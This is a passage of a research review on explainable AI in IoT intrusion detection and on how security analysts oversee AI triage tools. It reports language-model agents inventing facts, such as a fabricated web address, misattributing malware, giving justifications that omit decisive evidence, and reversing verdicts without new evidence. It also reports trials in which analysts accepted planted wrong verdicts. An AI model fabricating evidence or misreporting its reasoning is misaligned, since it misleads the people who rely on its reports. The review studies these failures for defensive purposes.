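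LIME kept more features on all three datasets, but this does not make it more reliable. The changes were meant to reverse the detector's verdict, and the detector may have different reasons for a new verdict. If a lower packet rate brings the camera's score below the alert threshold, a good explanation should change too. LIME's stability on BoT-IoT may partly mean that its explanations did not change when the detector's reasons did.

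Other results from Munilla and Khammas support that reading. The features DeepFool changed matched SHAP's top features more often than LIME's. The researchers also added a meaningless feature to the data before training. After DeepFool's changes, LIME ranked this feature first on BoT-IoT and gave it undue weight on the other two datasets, while SHAP was less affected. They illustrate this with example explanations but give no rate, so it is unclear how often an analyst would run into the problem.

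People can also manipulate explanations, so good results on ordinary traffic don't guarantee reliable explanations when someone has a reason to mislead the reader.

### Agreement with the analysts' own list

Kalakoti and colleagues have evaluated explanations for IoT botnet detection and for alerts from a working SOC. Their botnet study, *Improving IoT Security With Explainable AI* (2024), used three datasets and found that SHAP beat LIME on fidelity, stability and simplicity. Both methods did well on an XGBoost detector.

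The later study used alerts that the Suricata program raised at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia between January and March 2022. A neural network classified groups of alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers explained 2,000 of its decisions with four methods, including two that need access to a neural network's internals, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature as the input changes from a baseline record to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the activity of the network's units with their activity on a reference record.

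The university's analysts also named five features they considered most useful for judging an alert, including how often the detection rule fires each day and how closely the alert resembles earlier ones.

| Method | Fidelity (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | Analysts' five features in the method's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 3.4 |
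| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.7 |

Here LIME had slightly higher fidelity than SHAP but was far less stable, while in Munilla and Khammas's test LIME was more stable. The studies used different detectors and defined a small change differently. Kalakoti and colleagues compared nearby records with the same predicted class, so they had less reason to expect the explanation to change. This research doesn't support a general ranking of SHAP and LIME, so a security team has to test both on its own detector, with changes like those it expects in its own traffic.

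A match with the analysts' list shows only that an explanation looks sensible to analysts, although the researchers treat the overlap as validation. If the network based a decision on a port number, a faithful explanation has to include the port, even though no analyst listed it. The comparison is more useful as a check on the network, because a mismatch in a high-fidelity explanation is a reason to ask what the network has learned.

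The neural network misclassified only 15 of 4,000 test alerts, half of which were important, so almost all the explanations described correct decisions. The averages therefore provide little evidence about the explanations when the model is wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help.

### Finding the manipulated sensor in a water plant

In an industrial plant, researchers can check whether an explanation is correct, because each feature is the reading or setting of a physical component and whoever staged the attack knows which component they manipulated. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) used 67 manipulations from two water systems in Singapore and 89 from a simulated chemical process. Their neural-network detectors predicted the plant's next state from the previous 50 time steps and raised an alarm when the total prediction error was too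 high.

The simplest explanation ranks the components by their individual prediction errors. Earlier researchers found the manipulated component near the top of such a ranking in eight of ten attacks. In the larger test, the manipulated component ranked first in only 24–39% of the detected attacks, depending on the detector, and was outside the top ten in 28–34%.

SHAP did worse than the simple ranking. On average, it placed the manipulated component 19–22% of the way down the list, compared with 14–19% for the simple ranking. An engineer with 50 components to inspect would typically reach the right one at about the tenth attempt with SHAP and the eighth with the simple ranking.

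Much of the problem was timing. In one attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor caused part of the plant to shut down. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to set off the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after the plant had reacted and the total error had grown. By then, an explanation could accurately describe the errors behind the alarm and still not rank the manipulated sensor first.

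Explanations were also less accurate for very early alarms, because most of the 50 steps the detector had examined came from before the attack. For one detector, SHAP placed the manipulated component 21% of the way down the list when the alarm came within the first 50 steps of the attack and 22% when it came after step 100. For alarms between those points, the figure was 7%, but only 12 of the 86 detected attacks fell into that period. An operator cannot choose the best moment to compute the explanation, because nobody knows yet when the attack began.

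Fung and colleagues therefore see more promise in using attributions after an incident than in real time. They also found that combining several methods worked better than using any one alone. Small manipulations of actuators with a few fixed settings, such as a valve that is either open or closed, were the hardest to trace.

The same thing could happen with the hospital camera. If an attacker logs in at midnight and the camera starts flooding an outside server at three, the explanation of the three o'clock alert will probably highlight the packet rate. That accurately explains why the alert went off, but an analyst looking for the break-in needs to know about the login three hours earlier.

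*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that SHAP and LIME are impractical for large water systems because they focus on individual features and neglect interactions between sensors and actuators. It proposes factorization machines, models that estimate the effects of pairs of features. With this method, an operator who sees an anomaly in a pump could identify a different component as the likely root cause.

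*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes a system that learns which sensor readings are normal for each actuator setting. A language model then uses those rules to suggest a likely cause and steps an operator can take to verify it. The study measured detection on three datasets but judged the explanations qualitatively, so it does not establish how often the suggested cause is right, although Fung and colleagues had measured this kind of accuracy on two of the same water systems.

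### Catching a detector that learned the wrong thing

Explanations have a stronger record as a tool for developers. A detector can score well on test data by relying on a quirk of data collection that will be missing or meaningless on a real network. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool for finding such problems before deployment. Trustee uses a trained detector and its training data to produce a decision tree that imitates the detector's verdicts.

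Trustee's decision tree describes the detector as a whole, while SHAP and LIME explain one decision at a time. An engineer who reads a few dozen individual explanations may miss the important pattern. Different samples of the data can produce different trees, so Trustee generates several and keeps the one that agrees most with the others. It measures fidelity by comparing the tree's decisions with the detector's.

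The engineer then uses the tree and an accompanying report to check whether the detector has learned a shortcut, depends on a coincidental correlation, or fails on traffic unlike its training data. Any one of these faults is enough to show that the detector is not trustworthy. Jacobs and colleagues point out that passing these checks does not prove the detector trustworthy, because it may have a fault that nobody thought to look for.

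CICIoT2023 may contain a shortcut. Tolay found that a packet count called Number dominated XGBoost's built-in feature ranking. Its median was 10 for harmless records and 100 for attacks, and about 89% of the test records had the same value. These round numbers may reflect how the packets were grouped more than how attackers behave, although Tolay leaves the question open.

Tolay then retrained XGBoost without Number, and its F1 score fell by only about 0.00002, so the detector did not need the feature even though it had relied on it heavily. This rules out a dependence on Number alone, but not a quirk in the dataset, because other features could carry the same information. An importance ranking can point to a possible problem, but testing for it requires an experiment such as retraining without the feature.

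Explanations do not reveal every flaw in a dataset. Tolay compared the rows of CICIoT2023 directly and found that 54.8% of the valid rows were duplicates of others in all 39 features. If a researcher splits such data at random, many test records will have an identical copy in the training data, and a detector can classify those correctly by memorising them. Tolay also found 905 combinations of feature values that appeared both as harmless traffic and as an attack, so no detector that sees only these features can always classify them correctly. Tolay removed the duplicates and conflicting labels before training, so the timing and stability results are not affected, but scores from studies that skipped this step may be too high.

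*A False Sense of Security?* (2022) examined detectors for industrial networks, where researchers had reported detection performance above 99%. When the study left some attacks out of the training data, the detectors did not generalise well enough to catch them. A list of important features would not have shown whether the detectors could generalise, because a feature that identifies every known attack may not help detect a new one.

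The same explanation can help a developer and mislead an analyst. Suppose a detector has learned to classify groups of 100 packets as attacks, and the hospital's gateway happens to summarise the camera's ordinary video in groups of 100. The detector raises an alert, and SHAP correctly attributes most of the score to the packet count. A developer who sees this for many cameras will suspect the training data. An analyst who sees it once, at night, may mistake the high packet count for a flood and isolate the camera. The explanation has perfect fidelity to the detector in both cases, but the analyst wrongly treats it as evidence about the camera.

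### Reasons written by a language model

A language model's written reasons may not describe what led to the verdict. The model may invent a fact, such as a login that never happened, or it may write only true sentences but leave out what determined the verdict.

Invented facts are easier to catch if the model has to cite its evidence. In Tsegai and colleagues' multi-agent system, the agent that proposes a verdict must cite specific entries in a record of all search results. A reviewer or a simple program can look up each entry. The model can still misread a real entry, but a login it invented stands out because there is no log record of it.

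Omissions in an explanation are harder to detect, because every sentence in it may still be accurate. The same study offers indirect evidence that omissions matter. In one of the simpler designs it tested, the model searches the logs repeatedly, choosing each search based on the results of the last. When no search returned any records, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. Across all five simpler designs, the dismissal rate for harmless alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether any search returned records.

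The pattern suggests that the model treated a lack of records as a sign of safety, although some attacks may also leave fewer records and so be harder to recognise. For the hospital camera, the model's explanation might correctly state that it found no related suspicious activity but omit that the camera keeps no security log.

A model can also generate arguments for opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When one design had the model review its own decisions, 74 of the 95 reversals involved no new records. A well-written justification is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right, since the model might have justified the other verdict just as fluently.

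Tsegai and colleagues scored only the verdicts, not the written justifications, so they give no rate for invented facts or missing reasons. The five designs ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may handle empty searches better. Structure made a large difference even without a newer model. A separate agent that judged the proposed verdicts against the evidence corrected 31 wrong ones and reversed no right ones.

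A more direct test would be to change one piece of evidence and run the model again. If removing the camera's new destination reverses the verdict, but the original justification mentioned only the packet rate, the justification left out decisive evidence. This test applies the idea of a counterfactual explanation to the written justification. It requires at least one extra run per piece of evidence, so a team would probably use it on a sample of alerts.

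For everyday triage, the record of searches may be more useful to a reviewer than the model's written explanation. It lists what the model looked for, which searches failed and which found nothing. In four of the five designs, the model found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before passing one to an analyst. In the design with repeated searches, for example, an average of 0.92 searches returned something before a dismissal, compared with 1.24 before an escalation. A reviewer who samples closed alerts could start with those where every search came back empty.

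## Do analysts correct the machine or approve what it says

A misleading justification does harm only if the person reading it accepts it. To measure how often that happens, researchers need verdicts they know are wrong and reviewers who don't know which ones are wrong. Few studies of security work have both. The most useful is a trial Microsoft ran on its own product, though it concerns suspicious emails rather than connected devices.

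### A trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. The agent labels each email as malicious or not malicious and writes a short justification. The participants were 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, who each judged 25 emails. Bono divided them at random into three groups:

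- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on screen and could open its justification. The emails it had labelled malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group, but knew nothing about the agent or its verdicts.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, leaving no mistakes to catch, so Bono planted some. To make a false negative, Bono changed the verdict on a real phishing email to "not malicious" and attached a justification that suited a harmless email of the same type. For example, a phishing email posing as a Microsoft 365 notice carried the agent's reasons for clearing a genuine notice.

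Each analyst's 25 emails included one planted false negative and one planted false positive. The agent's verdict was right on the other 23, four of which were phishing. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct, which was also true of their 25 emails. Participants who worked in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They got four points for correctly identifying a phishing email and one point for correctly identifying a harmless email.

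The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's answer, so its figures show how often people reach the same answer on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Chance of a gap this large if the AI had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | 37% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | 57% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% | 0.9% |
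| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% | 0.1% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the phishing email 46% of the time (about 26 of 56 people), compared with 17% in the control group (about 9 of 52). For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the rates were 54% and 48%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Was it rubber-stamping?

Bono, who works for the company that sells the agent, concludes that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". There is something to this. Someone who approved everything would have accepted all the malicious verdicts, right or wrong, while the aware group accepted 88% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. The aware group also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each against 1.9 in the control group. (The paper's table labels these figures as seconds, but they only fit its totals as minutes.)

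The comparison with the control group is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person saw only one planted false positive. About 30 of the 56 people with the AI accepted it, compared with 25 of the 52 without. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from roughly 13 percentage points fewer accepted false alarms to 25 points more. The trial didn't find rubber-stamping on malicious verdicts, but it can't rule out a sizeable amount.

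The order of the emails complicates both results. The aware group saw its malicious verdicts first, so analysts may have spent longer on them partly because they were still fresh or learning the task. The planted false negative always came later, among 20 emails that were otherwise harmless. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its error rates would show how much of the effect came from the order alone. Bono uses the blind group to analyse productivity but doesn't report that group's error rates on the planted mistakes.

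For the harmless verdicts, the table suggests that the AI changed how willing people were to call an email malicious more than how well they could tell the difference. Among emails that the agent had labelled harmless, the control group called 83% of the phishing and 35% of the genuine messages malicious. In the aware group, both figures fell, to 54% and 14%. Psychologists separate skill from willingness with a measure called d′:

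d′ = z(share of attacks called malicious) − z(share of harmless items called malicious)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means someone cannot tell attacks from harmless activity. The control group's figures give a d′ of about 1.3 and the aware group's about 1.2. These values are close, though rough because they come from group averages. The "not malicious" label made people miss more attacks but also raise many fewer false alarms.

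Approving everything would have been a good strategy. An analyst who copied all the agent's answers would have scored 35 of the 40 available points, while the rates in the table imply an average of about 33 for the aware group and 29 for the control group. That analyst would also have finished much sooner, and speed counted towards pay. Bono had safeguards against bad-faith work, but an honest participant who believed the stated accuracy still had little reason to check closely when the agent judged something harmless.

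*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the evidence against the machine, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. The trial can't distinguish the two because Bono doesn't report which files the analysts opened. The aware group spent 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, compared with 2.4 for the control group, which hints at the weak form, but the difference could be due to chance.

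### What happens to recall when nobody reads the "harmless" pile

Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this design, because reviewing those emails wastes analysts' time if they mostly agree with the harmless verdicts.

The trial's figures make the design's drawback easy to calculate. Suppose the agent labels 80% of phishing emails as malicious. Analysts confirm 88% of those and catch 54% of the phishing emails that the agent wrongly clears.

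Reviewing only "malicious" verdicts: 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

Reviewing everything: 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.54 = 0.81

Recall is therefore about 70% if analysts review only the emails the AI judged malicious and about 81% if they review every email. The control group, working without AI, found 79% of attacks. Bono reports both the 70% and the 79% and finds no statistically significant difference between them, which is fair for a comparison of two small groups. But the 70% and 81% figures come from the same analysts under two rules, and reviewing the emails the AI judged benign can only add to the attacks they find.

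Bono's case for efficiency is stronger. At the aware group's speed, reviewing the five malicious verdicts in each set took about 14 minutes and found 3.5 attacks on average. Reviewing the other 20 emails took 36 minutes and found about half an attack, while raising nearly three false alarms. An organisation would be paying for over an hour of an analyst's time to find each additional phishing email. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of missing one, which the trial doesn't measure.

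The paper's main results, 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute and a 77% higher F1 score, assume the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails. Only 11 of those emails were malicious, though, and an agent with 80% recall would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Bono says 80% is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. With precision and recall both at 80%, the gains fall to 5.0 times as many attacks found per minute and a 48% higher F1 score. About four-fifths of the gain in speed comes from the agent removing harmless emails from the queue, and the rest comes from showing analysts its verdicts and reasons.

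Even the 81% may be too high, because Bono made the planted false negatives from emails that the agent had recognised as phishing, and its real misses are probably harder to spot. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, all five of the original triage methods missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts, so some attacks seem to be hard for language models however a team organises the models. If such attacks are hard for people too, analysts would catch fewer than 54% of them.

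### Fourteen months inside a university's operations centre

A trial of under an hour can't show what analysts do once a tool is part of the job. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) studied a large university's SOC for 14 months. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts and built an AI assistant, the Companion, based on what they learned. It reads a ticket, searches the centre's logs, looks up addresses in outside databases and drafts the closing report. It can't change anything on the network, and a person has to close every ticket.

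The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026. Analysts reused all or part of the draft text on 98 tickets (91%) and kept its verdict on 72 (67%). On 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. They never added an action or made one stronger.

Analysts usually either kept a draft almost unchanged or wrote their own. Even when they rejected the recommended action, they kept most of the text. Measuring only the copied text would therefore have suggested that they approved almost everything, although they overruled the Companion on a third of its verdicts.

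Their changes went mostly in one direction. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analysts kept it | Analysts made it milder | Analysts made it more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

Many of the analysts' milder verdicts rested on local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts closed as harmless came from one rule, which flags a service that exposes a private computer to the internet. This is routine on a campus where students run their own machines, but the Companion could not look that up. Analysts also closed as harmless seven cases that the Companion had classified as malicious. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. The other six were judgement calls, and in four of them the firewall had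 already dropped the traffic.

### Why analysts wanted screenshots

At first, analysts hardly used the Companion. It reported its findings from other tools as text, which they wouldn't rely on even when it was correct. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. A language model can write a convincing search result without having run the search, so analysts have to check each one, and the tool saves them no time.

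In late May, the researchers made the software open the page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot. The Companion's model handled only text and could not have produced the image, so an analyst could see at a glance that the result was real. Analysts had always put such screenshots in their own reports, and they kept at least some of the Companion's screenshots in 90% of the later tickets. The Companion's share of the centre's tickets rose from almost nothing in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four, although a new report layout and changes in who was on shift also contributed. Only three of the 108 tickets predate the screenshots, too few to compare how analysts treated the drafts before and after the change.

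A screenshot proves that a lookup took place, but not that the lookup was relevant. In the Companion's clear error, the alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading. The Companion looked the malware up and reported it as though it were on the university's computer, a mistake that a genuine screenshot of the page would not have ruled out.

In another ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is a single case, and nobody knows how many fabrications analysts missed. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

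### What an agreement rate leaves out

Nobody independently re-investigated the 108 tickets, so the 67% agreement on verdicts doesn't measure accuracy. It would equal the Companion's accuracy if the analysts were always right, and vice versa. Any mistake an analyst adopted from the Companion also counts as agreement. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that analysts who had read the Companion's reasoning could not serve as independent judges of it.

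Analysts accepted all 38 verdicts that an alert was harmless. This doesn't show whether they checked, because careful reviewers would also have accepted all 38 if the verdicts were right. They may well have been right, since most alerts at a university are harmless. But in Microsoft's trial, where Bono knew the correct answers, it was the harmless verdicts that misled people.

The tickets aren't a random sample. Using the Companion was voluntary, and three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers were also evaluating a tool they had built. Management had not officially approved it, which may have made analysts more careful than they would be with a standard product. But by the end, one of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

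### Analysts' reasons when there is no AI

Some apparent deference to a machine may be ordinary triage. Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 analysts who had no AI help, and found that 83% of their verdicts were right but only 39% of their explanations were. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have been right 67% of the time.

The gap between judging an alert correctly and explaining it was widest for a false alarm caused by a developer's ordinary work. Eleven analysts judged it correctly, but only one could explain it. Some said that it felt normal. For a real infection, some analysts who gave the right verdict only repeated the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet", or pasted in the monitoring tool's output. Their verdicts count as correct, but their reasons add nothing to what the tool had already shown them.

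Several participants complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the company's equipment list. The best performers cross-checked several sources. Confidence and years of experience did not reliably predict who could explain a decision. The exercise allowed only about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly.

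If analysts often decide by intuition, a fluent AI justification would give them the reason they lack, whether or not it is correct. Neither study tests this directly. Bono's aware group saw verdicts and justifications together, so the trial can't show which persuaded people.

### How false alarms and early mistakes affect reviewers

A reviewer's habits also depend on how the system has behaved before. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had 52 volunteers, mostly computing students, judge simulated alarms about "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Each person saw 50 alarms, of which half were false in one group and 86% in the other. The analysis excludes one volunteer who failed an attention check.

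| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the drop in the second row comes from the smaller share of real attacks rather than from worse judgement, although Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate. If a reviewer escalates 80% of real attacks and 25% of false alarms, 76% of the escalations are real when there are 25 of each, but only 34% are real when there are 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms. Overall, both groups got about three-quarters of their decisions right.

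The extra time is harder to explain away, since everyone saw the same number of alarms and people in the second group still took 21 seconds on each instead of 16. The second group also caught a smaller share of the attacks on average (69% against 78%). This difference was not significant, but each person in that group had only seven attacks to find. Layman and Roden contrast this with a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, which found that people missed more attacks as these became rarer, though only once 99% of the messages were harmless. Layman and Roden's task took under half an hour, so neither of their results is much evidence of how people would perform over a whole shift.

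*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) followed participants through a longer series of alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI that was sometimes wrong. One group accepted more of its recommendations and decided faster over time. Another became sceptical after an early mistake and kept checking and overriding the AI even when its later advice was good. Confident wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right.

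This fits common experience, but the paper doesn't report the number of participants or any statistical tests, and some participants were not security analysts. It reports that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so they all met the same early mistakes, and the sceptics may have been the ones who noticed them. The study is a reason to test for lasting distrust, but it can't establish how common it is.

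Analysts' stated preferences also tend towards extremes. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of handling an incident. They favoured either fully human or fully automated work and had little interest in a mixture, which is what approving or vetoing a machine's decisions involves. Stated preferences may not predict behaviour, though. The analysts at the university readily accepted a shared arrangement once it saved them time.

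### Airport screeners and pilots

Airport security is a useful test because researchers can control which bags contain weapons. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professional screeners on realistic X-ray images and included 99 of them in the analysis. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around possible bombs. It caught 48 of the 64 bombs.

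The screeners found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. Even if they confirmed every bomb that the detector had framed, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 that it missed. They didn't take the lack of a frame as proof that a bag was safe.

The screeners' job may explain this. The detector looked only for explosives, so screeners had to search every bag for guns and knives regardless of its result. They had also trained for years on similar images and could see the evidence themselves.

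When the detector framed a harmless object elsewhere in the bag, the share of knives that screeners missed rose by about eight percentage points. An explanation that highlights the wrong feature of a traffic record might distract an analyst in a similar way, though none of these studies tested that.

Pilots have shown the opposite weakness. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same error. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to report.

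### Do people check alarms and trust all-clears?

Bono's results and the university's tickets both suggest that reviewers question the machine's alarms but accept its verdicts that something is harmless. The other experiments with known answers fit this pattern less well.

| Study | Followed a wrong alarm or instruction | Missed a problem that the system had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Bono: security analysts | 54% (48% without AI) | 46% (17% without AI) |
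| Skitka: students in a flight task | 65% | 41% (3% without the aid) |
| Jovchevski and colleagues: pilots in the 1992 study | 75% (25% with a traditional checklist) | Not tested |
| Huegli and colleagues: airport screeners | Much less often than a right alarm | At most 40% |

People followed wrong alarms at least half the time in three of the four studies. In Bono's trial, the AI made a large difference for all-clears but little or no difference for alarms. Analysts without AI were nearly as likely to flag the same harmless emails, presumably because those emails looked suspicious. The comparison with the control group is the right one for judging whether AI makes reviewers worse, but the 54% matters more for judging whether a reviewer will stop a wrong action, and by that measure the safeguard failed more often than it worked.

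The asymmetry may also arise because participants knew which verdicts were less reliable. Bono told them that harmless verdicts were right 95% of the time and malicious ones 80%, so it made sense to check the malicious ones harder. If so, people trust whichever verdict is usually right, which in security work is nearly always the all-clear.

The effort of correcting the machine probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a working SOC, rejecting an alarm usually closes the case, while rejecting an all-clear opens an investigation. In Bono's trial, either answer was a single choice on a form, so the effect could be larger on a real shift.

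The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts four studies that did not find automation bias and nine that did. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. This is a good reason to distrust figures from students and online workers, but a weaker reason to dismiss Bono's result, because those participants were professionals doing a familiar task for money.

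### From emails to cameras and pumps

None of these experiments tested people on alerts from cameras, pumps or sensors. Moosmann and colleagues' SOC monitors some industrial equipment, but their six cases were ordinary network and computer alarms. Applying the results to connected devices therefore takes some guesswork.

A detector raises no alert for traffic it judges harmless, so the question of whether people trust all-clears comes up only when a second system, such as a language model, sorts the alerts and closes some of them. Suppose the hospital camera sets off an alert at night, and the model closes it with a note that the camera was fetching a firmware update. If an attacker controls the camera, the mistake closely resembles Bono's planted false negative, which also came with a plausible reason taken from a harmless case.

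The reviewer at the hospital would also have less evidence than Bono's analysts, who could see the whole email, including its links and attachments. The camera may keep no log, and the hospital may have no record of whose address it contacted. Layman and Roden cite earlier experiments in which people who could not verify an alarm drifted towards accepting all alarms or ignoring all of them. If IoT reviewers respond the same way, they would accept more false alarms and dismiss more real ones than email analysts do. The model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* assumes that an analyst recognises 90% of attacks, which is close to the 88% that Bono measured for correctly flagged phishing but would be too high for an analyst who can't see the evidence.

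Attacks are also far rarer on a real network than in any of these tests. A fifth of the emails in Bono's trial were malicious, and 24% of the bags in the airport study contained a weapon or a bomb. At NCSA, about one alert in 13,000 related to a successful attack. A reviewer there could approve verdicts of "harmless" for months without coming across a wrong one, and would have little reason to keep checking.

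Nobody has measured how often people would approve a mistaken recommendation to isolate an infusion pump. They might be more careful because a patient is involved, or they might follow it, as most of the pilots followed theirs, because the situation looks like an emergency and the recommended action offers a way to end it.

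## What makes reviewers catch more mistakes

Analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted about half of the mistakes planted in the AI's output. To improve on this, a security team can change what reviewers see, when they see it, or who else looks at the alert. The team also has to measure whether the change worked, because reviewers who feel better informed do not necessarily catch more mistakes.

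### Four styles of explanation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on a security alert. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style:

- **Confidence display:** bars and colours that show how likely the AI thinks a threat is.
- **Written reason:** two or three sentences.
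- **Counterfactual:** for example, what the AI would recommend if the source were not on a threat list, sometimes with sliders to try other values.
- **Hybrid:** a confidence bar, with a written reason that the analyst can open.

| Style | Correct verdicts | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
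| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

Reviewers took less than a second longer with the hybrid than with the confidence display and reached about 16 more correct verdicts out of 96. The hybrid's lead over the counterfactual was small enough to be due to chance. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

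Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation with the AI's recommendation, so the results can't show that any of the four styles was better than no explanation. Rajhans doesn't report separate results for alerts the AI got wrong, so the hybrid may have helped people catch mistakes, or it may have persuaded them to follow good advice more often. The last column doesn't show which happened, because a person can also change a right verdict to a wrong one. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

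Asking analysts which explanations they want is a poor substitute for testing which ones help them catch mistakes. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?* (2025). Participants would accept output from a less accurate model if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst reasoned that information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in those cases, and that experience would show when not to rely on it. But analysts can't learn from mistakes that nobody discovers, such as an alert about the hospital camera that the AI wrongly closed.

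Unlike the survey, which asked people what they would do, an experiment cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) measured actual behavior. Participants coped best with wrong predictions in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

According to the interviews, analysts rarely looked at the scores for individual features during triage. They wanted to know where an email came from, whether a similar incident had happened before, and what to do next. In a pilot, Rastogi and colleagues found that explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. The explanations also increased how often analysts' trust matched the model's confidence, from 64% to 82% of the time, but this is an improvement only if the model's confidence is justified.

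### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Researchers outside security have debated for years whether explanations help people make better decisions with AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that explanations had improved results only in studies where the AI alone did better than both the person and the person–AI team. In such studies, people can raise their scores just by copying the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help still improved participants' decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

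*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) disputes the general conclusion that explanations don't help people catch an AI's mistakes. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort of doing the task themselves. In most earlier experiments, both took considerable and roughly equal effort, so an explanation gave people little reason to check. People catch more of the AI's mistakes when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task.

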